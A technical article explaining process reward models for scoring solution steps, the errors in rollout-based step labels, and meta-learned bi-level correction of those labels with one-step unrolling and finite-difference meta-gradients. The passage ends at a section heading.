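# Meta-learned correction of noisy step labels in process reward models

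## Process reward models and the errors in their step labels

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a solution to a problem, usually one written by a language model. Developers use the scores to choose among candidate solutions and as a reward when they train language models by reinforcement learning. Training a PRM takes many step labels, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that rate each step, and human experts are too expensive to supply them all. Most training sets therefore use estimated labels. A language model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the label is the fraction of those attempts that reach the right answer. Many of these labels are wrong. One remedy, meta-learned label correction, adjusts the noisy labels until a PRM trained on them does well on a small set of examples with trustworthy labels. Whether this can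 work depends on which errors the labels contain, which in turn depends on how developers produce them.

### Scoring steps and choosing among solutions

The simpler alternative to a PRM is an outcome reward model (ORM). In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an ORM takes a problem and a complete solution and outputs the probability that the final answer is correct, while a PRM takes the problem and the first $t$ steps and outputs the probability that step $t$ is correct. The problem and the first $t$ steps together form a partial solution, $s_t$.

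An ORM is easy to train, because a program can compare final answers with an answer key, but a single score for a long solution doesn't show where the solution went wrong. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI trained a PRM on human labels instead. Their labellers read solutions to competition problems and marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. On 224 recent exam questions in mathematics and science, the PRM picked a correct solution out of 100 candidates 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for an ORM and 61.3% for a majority vote over final answers. Lightman and colleagues also argued that step-level scores are safer, because they reward reasoning that people endorse rather than any reasoning that reaches a correct answer.

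The test they used, Best-of-N selection, is also the most common practical use of a PRM. The policy model (the language model whose solutions need scoring) writes $N$ solutions to one problem, the reward model scores them, and the user keeps the solution with the highest score. With an ORM that is all there is to it. A PRM returns one score per step, $r_1, \dots, r_T$, and the user has to condense them into one number. Practice varies:

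- Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores, which gives the probability that every step is correct.
- Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, take the minimum, so that a solution counts for as much as its weakest step.
- Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *FunPRM*, take the mean, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$.
- Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, use the mean for most of the PRMs they compare, the minimum for one and the plain sum for another.

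The method used to combine step scores can change which solution ranks first. Suppose one solution has four steps with scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9, and another has three steps with scores of 0.7 each. The first ranks higher by the mean (0.775 against 0.7) and the sum (3.1 against 2.1), but the second ranks higher by the minimum (0.7 against 0.4) and the product (0.343 against 0.292). The sum also favours long solutions, since every extra step adds to the total.

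### From a partial solution to a label

Wang and colleagues introduced the automatic labels that most later work builds on. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and measured that potential by sampling.

Suppose a policy model is asked how much change a customer should get from a 20-euro note after buying 4 pens at 3 euros each. The answer is 8 euros, but the model's first step is "the pens cost 4 + 3 = 7 euros", which is wrong. The partial solution $s_1$ is the question plus this step. A developer feeds $s_1$ back to the policy model, or to a substitute model, and samples $K = 8$ completions, called rollouts. In six of them, the model continues from the 7 and ends at 13. In the other two, it rechecks the price, replaces 7 with 12 and ends at 8. A checking program then compares the eight final answers $a^{(1)}, \dots, a^{(8)}$ with the reference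 answer $a^*$.

A soft label is the share of rollouts that end correctly:

$$\hat{y}_t^{\,\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\{a^{(k)} = a^*\}$$

where $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement in braces holds and 0 otherwise. Here the soft label is 2/8 = 0.25. A hard label is 1 if at least one rollout ends correctly:

$$\hat{y}_t^{\,\text{hard}} = \max_{k} \mathbb{1}\{a^{(k)} = a^*\}$$

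The hard label here is 1, so it marks a plain mistake as a correct step. If the model had begun with "4 × 3 = 12", perhaps seven of the eight rollouts would have ended at 8 and one would have made a subtraction error. The soft label would then be 0.875, slightly below the 1 that a correct step should get, and the hard label would again be 1.

The same procedure works for programs, where the steps are lines or, in *FunPRM*, whole functions, and the final check runs the finished program on a set of tests. The PRM learns to predict the label from the partial solution, typically with a squared-error loss for soft labels and a cross-entropy loss for hard ones. Sampling takes most of the compute. A ten-step solution with eight rollouts per step needs 80 completions, so $K$ is usually kept at 8 or 16.

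### Where the errors come from

Let $p$ be the probability that a single rollout from a given partial solution ends correctly. A soft label estimates $p$ from $K$ independent trials. On average it equals $p$, and its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}$$

For $K = 8$ and $p = 0.5$, the label's standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/8} \approx 0.18$. A partial solution with an even chance of success gets the label 0.5 only 27% of the time, and its label is off by 0.25 or more 29% of the time. This sampling error shrinks slowly with more rollouts. Going from 8 to 32 rollouts per step halves it to about 0.09.

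A hard label is positive if at least one of $K$ rollouts succeeds. The chance of this is $1-(1-p)^K$, which approaches 1 as $K$ grows for any $p$ above zero. If the policy model reaches the correct answer from a bad step one time in twenty, the step has a 34% chance of a positive label at $K = 8$, 56% at $K = 16$ and 96% at $K = 64$. Wang and colleagues saw this effect when they labelled 160 steps of grade-school problems by hand. Hard labels agreed with the human labels 86% of the time at four rollouts, but agreement fell as they added more, which they attributed to false positives. Soft labels kept moving closer to the human labels.

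Even a perfect estimate of $p$ only describes how well one particular model does from that point on. This dependence on the policy model causes false positives when a later step repairs a wrong one, as in the two lucky rollouts about the pens. It also causes false negatives when the model makes a mistake after a correct step, which happens most on problems it rarely solves. More rollouts reduce neither kind of error, because they only make the estimate of $p$ more precise, and $p$ does not measure whether the step itself is correct.

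*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studied these errors using *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems in which experts have marked the first wrong step, if there is one. Four open models each produced eight rollouts per step, and Ding and colleagues compared the first step that had no successful rollout with the experts' mark. Labels that placed the error too early came mostly from models that could rarely solve the problem. Of the two models shown in detail, the stronger, a Qwen model, placed the error too late mainly on problems it solved easily, where it was good at repairing mistakes, while the Llama model's late placements were spread more evenly. Using a stronger completing model therefore replaces some false negatives with false positives.

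That trade may explain why a better model does not reliably give better labels. Xie and colleagues checked hard labels against the human ones in PRM800K, using seven Qwen2.5 models to generate the rollouts, and found accuracies between 0.61 and 0.67. The 32-billion-parameter model reached 0.63, slightly below a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues had found that larger completing models gave labels closer to human judgement, but on far easier problems. PRM800K also consists largely of convincing wrong solutions deliberately selected for labelling, so it probably contains more mistakes for a model to repair than an ordinary sample would. Xie and colleagues went on to propose a correction that detects such repairs and retrains the PRM with its own confident scores.

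Researchers disagree about whether policy dependence is an error. Wang and colleagues define a step's quality as its potential to lead to the right answer. By that definition, a wrong step that the model usually repairs deserves a fairly high label. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) object in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that this describes a value model, which predicts future success, whereas a PRM should judge whether the current step is correct. Wang and colleagues' definition is arguably the useful one for deciding which partial solution to continue, but not for finding the mistake in a solution.

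The last source of error is the final check itself. Back with the pens, a rollout might keep the wrong total of 7, slip again in the subtraction and land on 8 by luck. Nothing has been repaired, yet the answer matches. Lightman and colleagues already warned that grading by final answer passes such solutions, and on hard problems they are common. Zheng and colleagues looked at solutions with correct final answers from twelve open models and counted how many contained a faulty step. The share was 3.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, 18.8% on the competition problems of MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four. (Some of those faulty steps will have been repaired later in the solution, so the figures mix checker error with the kind of false positive described above.)

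*Checking the Checkers*, a survey by Gupta and Joshi (2026), reports that rule-based programs that compare mathematical answers almost never accept a wrong answer, with a precision of at least 0.99, but reject 7 to 14% of the right ones, often because the notation differs. Tests for code tend to make the opposite error and accept wrong programs. Expanding the tests of HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, 80-fold lowered measured pass rates by up to 28.9%.

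Errors in unit tests matter especially for label correction because *FunPRM*, by Zhang and colleagues, treats unit tests as its source of clean labels. Stricter tests can catch more incorrect programs, but they can also reject correct ones. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports that, on 120 of 257 problems, adding machine-generated tests lowered the share of incorrect programs that passed. On 134 of the 257, the added tests failed some programs that had counted as correct, in some cases because a new test was invalid. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes an audit of 2,821 programs that had passed a weak set of tests and failed a stronger one. An early version of the audit rules classed 68.84% of them as truly wrong. After further revisions, the figure was 47.57%, and the remainder had failed for reasons such as extra tests that reject correct code.

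The effect of an imperfect checker on a soft label is easy to write down. If the checker passes a wrong solution with probability $\rho^+$ and fails a right one with probability $\rho^-$, and these rates do not vary from one solution to the next, the error model in Gupta and Joshi gives an expected soft label of

$$\rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\,p$$

The expected soft label does not depend on the number of rollouts $K$. For a partial solution with no hope of success ($p = 0$) and a checker that passes 5% of wrong solutions, the soft label averages 0.05, which is harmless. The hard label is positive if any rollout passes, which with eight rollouts has probability $1 - 0.95^8$, or 34%. In practice, the checker's mistakes also tend to cluster on particular problems. One study in the survey found a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures across eight responses to the same problem, though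 the problem's difficulty may explain part of that. Of these errors, a larger sampling budget removes only sampling error.

### Comparing Monte Carlo, machine-judge and human labels

Zhang and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, measured how much these errors harm a trained PRM by fine-tuning 7-billion-parameter PRMs on labels from different sources. Labels computed from rollouts are called Monte Carlo labels, after the general term for estimation by random sampling. To produce their own, they collected 860,000 solutions and sampled eight rollouts per step. For the machine-judge labels, they had a larger language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, identify the first error in each of the same solutions. The human labels came from PRM800K, which had about 264,000 samples after they removed overlap with the test data. They also trained on the published Math-Shepherd dataset.

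Each PRM was then tested on Best-of-8 selection and *ProcessBench*. In Best-of-8 selection, the PRM chose among eight solutions to each problem from seven mathematics benchmarks, using the product of step scores as the solution score. On *ProcessBench*, it had to locate the first wrong step or report that there was none. The *ProcessBench* F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with an error and accuracy on solutions without one, so a PRM that approves everything scores close to zero.

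| Labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | *ProcessBench* F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo (Qwen team's data) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Machine judge (same solutions) | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The three sets of labels other than Math-Shepherd's rank in opposite orders on the two tests. Human labels come last of the three on Best-of-8 and first, by a wide margin, on finding errors.

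Machine-judge labels beat Monte Carlo labels by 6.4 points on *ProcessBench*, and this is the cleanest comparison because only the labels differ. The larger gap to the human labels is harder to interpret because PRM800K also uses different problems and a different model to write the solutions. Human labels are noisy too. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of PRM800K's labels are wrong, and Zheng and colleagues, who required three experts to agree on each solution, discarded about 30% of their solutions.

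The results by difficulty fit policy dependence. On GSM8K, the PRM trained on the Qwen team's Monte Carlo labels had the highest F1, 74.0, compared with 68.2 for the PRM trained on human labels. On Omni-MATH, its F1 fell to 19.8, compared with 44.3. On OlympiadBench, it recognised only 41.3% of the flawless solutions as flawless, while the PRM trained on human labels recognised 87.3%. This would be expected if the training labels contained many false negatives because the completing model had failed on hard problems after correct steps. The PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data erred in the opposite direction. It recognised 93.8% of the flawless OlympiadBench solutions but located the error in only 7.4% of the faulty ones.

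Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic sources in a method they call consensus filtering. They kept a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and the machine judge agreed on the location of the first error, which left about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on this remainder was clearly better at finding errors than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and roughly matched one trained on all the judge's labels. Filtering therefore reduces the training data but requires more labelling, since every solution needs both kinds of label. Because the judge's labels alone did about as well as the filtered set, much of the gain over Monte Carlo labels may come from the judge.

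Filtering revealed a difference between hard and soft labels that noise had hidden. On unfiltered data, PRMs trained on either kind reached the same average F1 of 40.2. After the team filtered a larger set of 3 million samples down to 1.5 million, hard labels did substantially better. Their explanation is that a correct step should have the label 1, and a soft label of 0.6 or 0.8 makes it harder to distinguish from an incorrect one. This result would have been hard to predict from Wang and colleagues' finding that soft labels are closer to human judgement, although they too saw no real difference between PRMs trained on either kind.

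None of this showed up in Best-of-8. All four PRMs scored within 1.6 points of one another and below majority voting, which scored 66.2. The main reason is that Best-of-N grades only final answers. When a policy model reaches right answers through faulty steps, a PRM that correctly marks those solutions down gets no credit and may lose points, while a PRM that misses the faults loses nothing. *ProcessBench* contains 259 Omni-MATH solutions of this kind. The PRM trained on human labels found the faulty step in 28.2% of them, and the one trained on the Math-Shepherd data found it in 1.2%.

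Some PRMs seem to act like ORMs. For four publicly released models, Zhang and colleagues found that the lowest step score fell on the last step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. When a solution's score is the minimum or product of its step scores, that last step largely determines the ranking. Wang and colleagues had reported that their automatic labels beat PRM800K at Best-of-N selection on MATH, and credited their larger dataset and its closer match to the solutions being tested. Greater tolerance for correct answers reached through faulty reasoning could also have contributed.

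A PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels predicts the chance of eventual success, so multiplying its scores across steps counts that chance repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using only the last step's score for such PRMs, and report that it works better. In their more detailed results, however, the product averaged higher for three public PRMs of this type, with 64.2, 64.2 and 64.9 against 64.1, 63.9 and 63.1 for the last step's score.

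### What noisy labels do to training

*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies PRMs for problems that combine text and images. The training dataset has 565,000 solutions with 3.17 million steps, each labeled using 16 rollouts. A PRM trained on a random quarter of the data reached an F1 of 63.37 on a benchmark with human step labels, compared with 65.12 for one trained on the full set. More data of the same kind evidently added little, and Li, Huang and colleagues looked for the reason in the gradient, the vector that determines how training adjusts the model after each example.

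Their analysis simplifies the PRM to a logistic regression. Let $\phi$ be the vector of numbers by which the model represents a partial solution, $q$ the probability of correctness that an ideal PRM would assign to it, and $Y$ its label, 0 or 1. For a PRM that has already reached the ideal parameters, the gradient from this one step is $(q - Y)\phi$. With accurate labels the gradient averages out to zero, and its variance is $q(1-q)\lVert\phi\rVert^2$. Now let each label flip, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, with probability $\eta$. The mean squared length of the gradient becomes

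$$\big((1-4\eta)\,q(1-q) + \eta\big)\,\lVert\phi\rVert^2$$

The first term carries the information about the step, and noise shrinks it. The second is noise alone. For a step that is almost certainly correct, with $q = 0.95$, the factor in front of $\lVert\phi\rVert^2$ is 0.0475 when labels are accurate. If a fifth of labels flip, it rises to 0.21, and 0.2 of that is noise. Once a quarter of labels flip, the first term vanishes. (Strictly, the expression is a second moment. It equals the variance when labels are accurate, and with flipped labels it also includes a squared bias, because the average gradient is then no longer zero.)

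The formula assumes that every label is equally likely to flip in either direction, which is not true of Monte Carlo labels. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and examine which labels are least reliable. Under the usual rule, a step is positive if any of its 16 rollouts succeeds, so one success counts for as much as sixteen. They call a positive label unreliable if the true success rate $p$ is below some threshold, and show that the probability of this falls steadily as the number of successes rises. For example, if the threshold is 0.25 and all values of $p$ are equally likely beforehand, a positive label based on one success in 16 has about a 95% probability of being unreliable, while one based on eight successes has about a 1% probability. Li and colleagues conclude that positive labels with very few successful rollouts act like flipped labels, because the step is in effect wrong and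 some rollout happened to succeed anyway.

Their experiments only partly support this. They trained PRMs on different quarters of the data. One quarter contained the solutions with the lowest average soft labels, and therefore many weakly supported positives. Another favoured solutions with both positive and negative steps. The shares of negative steps were similar, 12.6% and 11.0%. The mixed quarter did only slightly better, with an F1 of 64.70 against 64.18, and both beat the random quarter, in which only 3.6% of steps were negative. Having enough negative examples seems to have mattered at least as much as avoiding doubtful positives.

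Li and colleagues built a selection rule on both considerations. With $u$ as the share of positive steps in a solution and $R$ as the average soft label of those steps, a solution receives the score

$$\big(u(1-u) + \alpha\big)\,R$$

where $\alpha$ is a small constant, 0.05 in their best setting. A solution with four positive steps out of five and an average soft label of 0.6 gets 0.126. A solution with only positive steps and an average of 0.9 gets 0.045. Training on the top tenth of the data by this score gave an F1 of 65.46, level with the full dataset; a random tenth gave 62.86. With a second base model the top tenth fell about one point short of the full data, and the top quarter matched it.

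Li and colleagues found that relabeling weakly supported positives as negatives lowered performance, though it should have helped if those labels really were flipped. F1 on the full data dropped from 65.12 to 64.26 when a positive label required at least two successes in 16, and to 63.02 when it required at least three. Soft labels did worse still, at 61.54. Zhang and colleagues had seen the same trend in text-only mathematics, where every increase in the threshold for a positive label made both of their test results worse. A single success in 16 can mean that a rollout repaired a wrong step, or that the step was right and the rest of the problem was too hard for the policy model. The count of successes alone is not enough to distinguish these cases.

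## Step labels as parameters of a bi-level objective

Correcting the labels therefore requires evidence beyond the rollout counts. For programming problems, unit tests of the finished programs provide such evidence. *DreamPRM-Code* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) uses the test results to correct the labels of earlier steps. *FunPRM*, by largely the same team, develops the method further.

The central idea is to treat step labels as adjustable numbers, like the parameters of the PRM itself, rather than as fixed data. One set of labels is better than another if a PRM trained on it scores finished programs more accurately, so labels can be compared without knowing the true label of any step.

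### Two nested problems

Let $X$ stand for the partial solutions in the training data and $Y$ for their current labels, which start out as Monte Carlo labels. The PRM is $f_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far its scores are from their targets. The lower level is ordinary PRM training:

$$\theta^*(Y) = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(X),\, Y\big)$$

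Here $\theta^*(Y)$ is the set of parameters that training on the labels $Y$ produces, so different labels give a different PRM. The upper level measures that PRM's loss on the clean set, which consists of finished solutions $X_{\text{clean}}$ and their unit-test outcomes $Y_{\text{clean}}$, and minimizes it over the labels:

$$\min_{Y}\, \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta^*(Y)}(X_{\text{clean}}),\, Y_{\text{clean}}\big)$$

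The problem is bi-level because the objective of one minimization depends on the solution of another. The clean outcomes appear only in the upper level, so the PRM never trains on them. They affect it only by changing the step labels.

The bi-level objective predates its use for PRMs. In *Meta Label Correction for Noisy Label Learning*, Zheng, Awadallah and Dumais (2021) used the same two levels to classify images and text, but had a small network output the corrected labels instead of adjusting each label freely. They also used part of each clean batch to train the main classifier in the lower level, because it was harder to train on uncertain corrected labels alone.

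Solving the problem exactly is out of the question for a model of any size. Every small change to the labels would require training the PRM again from start to finish before anyone could measure the effect. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace the full training run in *FunPRM* with a single gradient step from the current parameters:

$$\hat\theta(Y) = \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta\, \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(X),\, Y\big)$$

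$$\min_{Y}\, \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\hat\theta(Y)}(X_{\text{clean}}),\, Y_{\text{clean}}\big)$$

From here on, $\eta$ is the lower-level learning rate, not the rate at which labels flip. *FunPRM* keeps the Monte Carlo labels fixed and learns a correction for each one. The PRM trains on their sum, clipped to $[0, 1]$. As long as the sum stays inside that range, the gradient with respect to the correction is the same as the gradient with respect to the corrected label, so $Y$ can stand for the corrected labels.

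The shortcut, one-step unrolling, comes from *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018), a method for designing neural networks by gradient descent. Its upper level adjusts the network's structure and its lower level trains the weights. Liu and colleagues knew of no convergence guarantee, but reported that the procedure converged in practice when $\eta$ was well chosen.

### One training iteration

With one-step unrolling, the PRM and its labels improve side by side. A single iteration goes as follows:

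1. Draw a batch of partial solutions with their current labels, and a batch of finished solutions with their unit-test outcomes.
2. Take a trial step: compute $\hat\theta$ from the partial solutions and their labels.
3. Score the finished solutions with the parameters $\hat\theta$, and compute the loss and its gradient $v$ with respect to $\hat\theta$.
4. For each label in the batch, compute the meta-gradient, which is the derivative of the clean-set loss with respect to that label.
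5. Subtract the meta-gradient, times an upper-level learning rate, from the label, and cut the result off at 0 and 1.
6. Go back to $\theta$ and take the real training step with the new labels.

Some implementations skip the last step and keep $\hat\theta$ as the new parameters. A corrected label then has no effect until its partial solution appears in a later batch.

*DreamPRM-Code* trains a 3-billion-parameter PRM with a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ for the PRM and $10^{-2}$ for the labels. *FunPRM* uses a 7-billion-parameter model, lowers the learning rate for the labels to $10^{-3}$, and runs for 20,000 iterations with a batch size of 16.

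### The meta-gradient of a label

Step 4 is the heart of the method, and for a squared-error loss the derivative has a simple form. Write $s_i$ for the $i$-th partial solution in the batch and $y_i$ for its label. The lower-level loss is

$$\sum_i \big(f_\theta(s_i) - y_i\big)^2$$

and the trial step gives

$$\hat\theta = \theta - 2\eta \sum_i \big(f_\theta(s_i) - y_i\big)\, \nabla_\theta f_\theta(s_i)$$

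The vector $\nabla_\theta f_\theta(s_i)$ is the PRM's output gradient at $s_i$. It lists how much the score of $s_i$ would change with each parameter. Since $y_i$ occurs only once in the sum, its effect is easy to isolate: raising $y_i$ by a small amount $\Delta$ moves $\hat\theta$ by $2\eta\Delta\,\nabla_\theta f_\theta(s_i)$. By the chain rule, the clean-set loss then changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}}{\partial y_i} = 2\eta\, \nabla_\theta f_\theta(s_i)^{\top} v, \qquad v = \nabla_{\hat\theta}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(\hat\theta)$$

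The meta-gradient is thus $2\eta$ times the inner product of two vectors. (If the loss is an average over a batch of $B$ partial solutions, $2\eta$ becomes $2\eta/B$.) When the clean-set loss is also a squared error, over finished solutions $c_j$ with outcomes $o_j$, the formula expands to

$$4\eta \sum_j \big(f_{\hat\theta}(c_j) - o_j\big)\; \nabla_\theta f_\theta(s_i)^{\top}\, \nabla_{\hat\theta} f_{\hat\theta}(c_j)$$

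The first factor is the PRM's error on a finished solution, which is negative when a program that passed its tests gets too low a score. The second is the overlap between two output gradients, which is large and positive when parameter changes that raise the score of $c_j$ also raise the score of $s_i$. In that sense, the PRM represents the two similarly. Because the update subtracts the meta-gradient, the label of $s_i$ rises when the PRM under-scores good finished solutions that it represents similarly to $s_i$, and falls when it over-scores bad ones.

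A PRM with a single parameter is enough to see this in numbers. Its score is $\theta$ times a feature of the solution, and $\theta = 0.5$. Take the wrong first step about the pens, with its soft label of 0.25. Its feature is 1, so the PRM scores it 0.5. With $\eta = 0.1$, the trial step gives

$$\hat\theta = 0.5 - 0.1 \times 2 \times (0.5 - 0.25) = 0.45$$

Suppose the clean set contains one finished solution, also with feature 1, and its outcome is 1. The PRM now scores it 0.45, so the gradient of the clean-set loss is $2 \times (0.45 - 1) = -1.1$. The meta-gradient is $2 \times 0.1 \times 1 \times (-1.1) = -0.22$, and an upper-level step of size 1 raises the label from 0.25 to 0.47.

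If the outcome is 0 instead, the clean-set gradient is $2 \times 0.45 = 0.9$, the meta-gradient is 0.18, and the label falls to 0.07. In a third case, the PRM has a second parameter, the partial solution has features $(1, 0)$, and the finished one has features $(0, 1)$. The output gradient of the partial solution is then $(1, 0)$, and the first component of the clean-set gradient is zero, so their inner product is zero and the label stays at 0.25 whatever the outcome.

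The first step about the pens is wrong, so its label should be 0. The update moved the label the right way in one case and the wrong way in another, though the two cases differed only in the outcome of another solution. This can happen because the formula contains neither the true label nor the gap between $y_i$ and the PRM's score. The current labels help determine $\hat\theta$, but that affects every label in the batch alike.

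If the same batch also contains the correct first step, "4 × 3 = 12", with its label of 0.875, and the PRM does not yet distinguish the two steps and gives both the feature 1, the trial step ends at 0.525. If the finished solution is correct, both labels should rise by 0.19, to 0.44 for the wrong step and to 1, where it is capped, for the correct one. If the solution is incorrect, both should fall by 0.21, to 0.04 and 0.665. Either way, one label improves and the other gets worse, because the method can separate the two steps only to the extent that the PRM already represents them differently.

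In the first example, with the single correct outcome, the label reaches 1 in the fifth iteration, by which point the PRM's score has risen to 0.74. If the clean set instead contains two solutions with feature 1, one correct and one incorrect, the label and score both settle at 0.5. In this small model, a label moves toward the success rate of finished solutions with the same feature. This rate may not reflect whether the step itself is correct.

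Every label's meta-gradient contains the factor $v$, so the labels stop moving once the PRM fits the clean set. The same holds for methods that adjust how much each example counts. Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, prove for a simplified setting that such weights first separate good labels from bad ones, but that this separation is no longer guaranteed after the error on the clean set has become small. (In their formula, unlike the one for labels, the example's own error does appear as a factor.)

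Real PRMs depart from the simple formula in a few ways:

- The score in *FunPRM* is the probability of a "+" token relative to that of a "−" token. If $z$ is the difference between the two tokens' logits (their raw scores before conversion to probabilities), the output gradient is $f(1-f)\,\nabla_\theta z$. The factor $f(1-f)$ is 0.25 for a score of 0.5 but only about 0.01 for a score of 0.99, so with squared error a label barely moves when the PRM is confident about the step. With a cross-entropy loss in the lower level, the factor drops out and the meta-gradient is $\eta\,\nabla_\theta z(s_i)^{\top} v$.
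- Training in *FunPRM* changes only LoRA layers, which are small matrices added to an otherwise frozen model. Two solutions count as similar only if their output gradients overlap in those layers.
- The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but both PRMs train with Adam, an optimizer that gives each parameter its own step size. Zheng and colleagues allow for this by putting a diagonal matrix of the current step sizes between the two vectors of the inner product. The derivation in *FunPRM* has the single number $\eta$ in its place.

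Adam also helps when $\eta$ is small. At $\eta = 10^{-4}$, the label in the worked example would move from 0.25 to 0.2502 instead of 0.47. Updating the labels with Adam largely corrects this, because Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, which mostly cancels a constant factor such as $\eta$. With plain gradient descent, the upper-level step size has to grow as $\eta$ shrinks, so Zhang, Holtz and colleagues set it inversely proportional to $\eta$.

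### Avoiding second derivatives

For losses other than squared error, and for correction networks, the general form of the meta-gradient is

$$\nabla_Y \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} = -\eta\; \nabla^2_{Y,\theta}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{low}}(\theta, Y)\; v$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{low}}$ is the lower-level loss. The matrix $\nabla^2_{Y,\theta}\mathcal{L}_{\text{low}}$ has an entry for every pair of a label and a parameter, which makes it far too large to compute for a language model. The method needs only its product with $v$, however, and Liu and colleagues estimate that product with finite differences. They move the parameters a short way along $v$ and the same distance back,

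$$\theta^{\pm} = \theta \pm \epsilon v$$

and compare the ordinary first derivatives at the two points:

$$\nabla^2_{Y,\theta}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{low}}\; v \;\approx\; \frac{\nabla_Y \mathcal{L}_{\text{low}}(\theta^+, Y) - \nabla_Y \mathcal{L}_{\text{low}}(\theta^-, Y)}{2\epsilon}$$

The cost now grows with the number of labels plus the number of parameters, rather than with their product. They set $\epsilon$ to $0.01/\lVert v\rVert$, so the parameters always move a distance of 0.01. They found this accurate enough in all their experiments, and *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019) uses the same rule.

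For step labels and squared error, the estimate becomes simpler still. The derivative of $(f_\theta(s_i) - y_i)^2$ with respect to $y_i$ is $-2(f_\theta(s_i) - y_i)$, and in the difference between the two points the label cancels:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}}{\partial y_i} \approx 2\eta\; \frac{f_{\theta^+}(s_i) - f_{\theta^-}(s_i)}{2\epsilon}$$

In the first worked example, $v = -1.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01/1.1 \approx 0.0091$, so $\theta^+$ is 0.49 and $\theta^-$ is 0.51. The PRM's score at the first point is 0.02 lower at $\theta^+$ than at $\theta^-$. Dividing this difference of $-0.02$ by $2\epsilon$ gives $-1.1$, and multiplying by $2\eta$ gives $-0.22$ again. The match is exact because this PRM is linear. More generally, if a small shift in the direction that makes the PRM worse on finished solutions lowers the score of a partial solution, the label of that partial solution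 should rise.

Ordinary training takes one forward and one backward pass per batch. The iteration described above takes five such pairs: one for the trial step, one on the finished solutions, two at the shifted parameters and one for the real update. Keeping the trial step as the real update reduces this to four. *FunPRM* counts the two passes at the shifted parameters as backward passes, which the general formula requires. For a plain table of labels with squared error, two forward passes would be enough, because only the scores are needed.

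Rounding can make the estimate inaccurate. *FunPRM* trains in bfloat16, a number format with only two to three significant decimal digits. A shift of total length 0.01 spread over millions of parameters changes each one very little, and rounding can erase the change unless the software keeps a more precise copy of the weights.

*DARTS* also has a variant that takes less computation. It sets $\eta$ to zero in the upper level and so ignores the effect of the training step. This is possible because a network's structure affects its validation loss directly. Labels affect the clean-set loss only through training, so their meta-gradient is exactly zero when $\eta = 0$.

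A related shortcut, the first-order update, works badly for label correction. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization for Meta Label Correction in Noisy Label Learning* (Nguyen and Ta, 2026) applied it to the method of Zheng and colleagues, so that the correction network learned only from the noisy data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 40% of the labels subject to random replacement, the classifier fitted the clean examples well, but its test accuracy dropped markedly and the correction network became much worse at restoring the correct labels. The computationally demanding term that this update omits is evidently the one that carries information from the clean set to the labels.

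Zhang and colleagues implemented *DreamPRM-Code* with Betty, a software library for nested optimization introduced by Choe, Neiswanger and colleagues (*Betty*, 2022). The user defines each level's model, data, loss and optimizer, and states which level depends on which. Betty then runs the updates in the right order and computes the gradients between levels. It offers several methods for computing these gradients, including finite differences, and switching between them takes one line of code. Betty's finite-difference method differs slightly from that of *DARTS* because it shifts the parameters around $\hat\theta$, their value after the training step, instead of around $\theta$. The two versions agree for a linear PRM and should stay close for small $\eta$.

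Choe and colleagues compared these methods on a related task, learning how much weight to give each training image when some classes are rare. With one lower-level step per upper-level step, in the most unbalanced of three settings, they found:

| Gradient method | Test accuracy (%) | Memory (MiB) | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differentiating through the training step | 71.96 | 2,381 | 36.0 |
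| Implicit, with conjugate gradients | 66.23 | 2,435 | 67.4 |
| Implicit, with a Neumann series | 66.45 | 2,419 | 67.1 |
| Finite differences | 75.45 | 2,051 | 28.5 |

Finite differences used the fewest computing resources and were the most accurate. It is unclear why an approximation would outperform the exact derivative of the same step. The network was a small image classifier, so the ranking may not hold for PRMs. On a 110-million-parameter language model, the same reweighting method ran out of memory until Choe and colleagues switched to lower-precision numbers.

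### The bias of one-step unrolling

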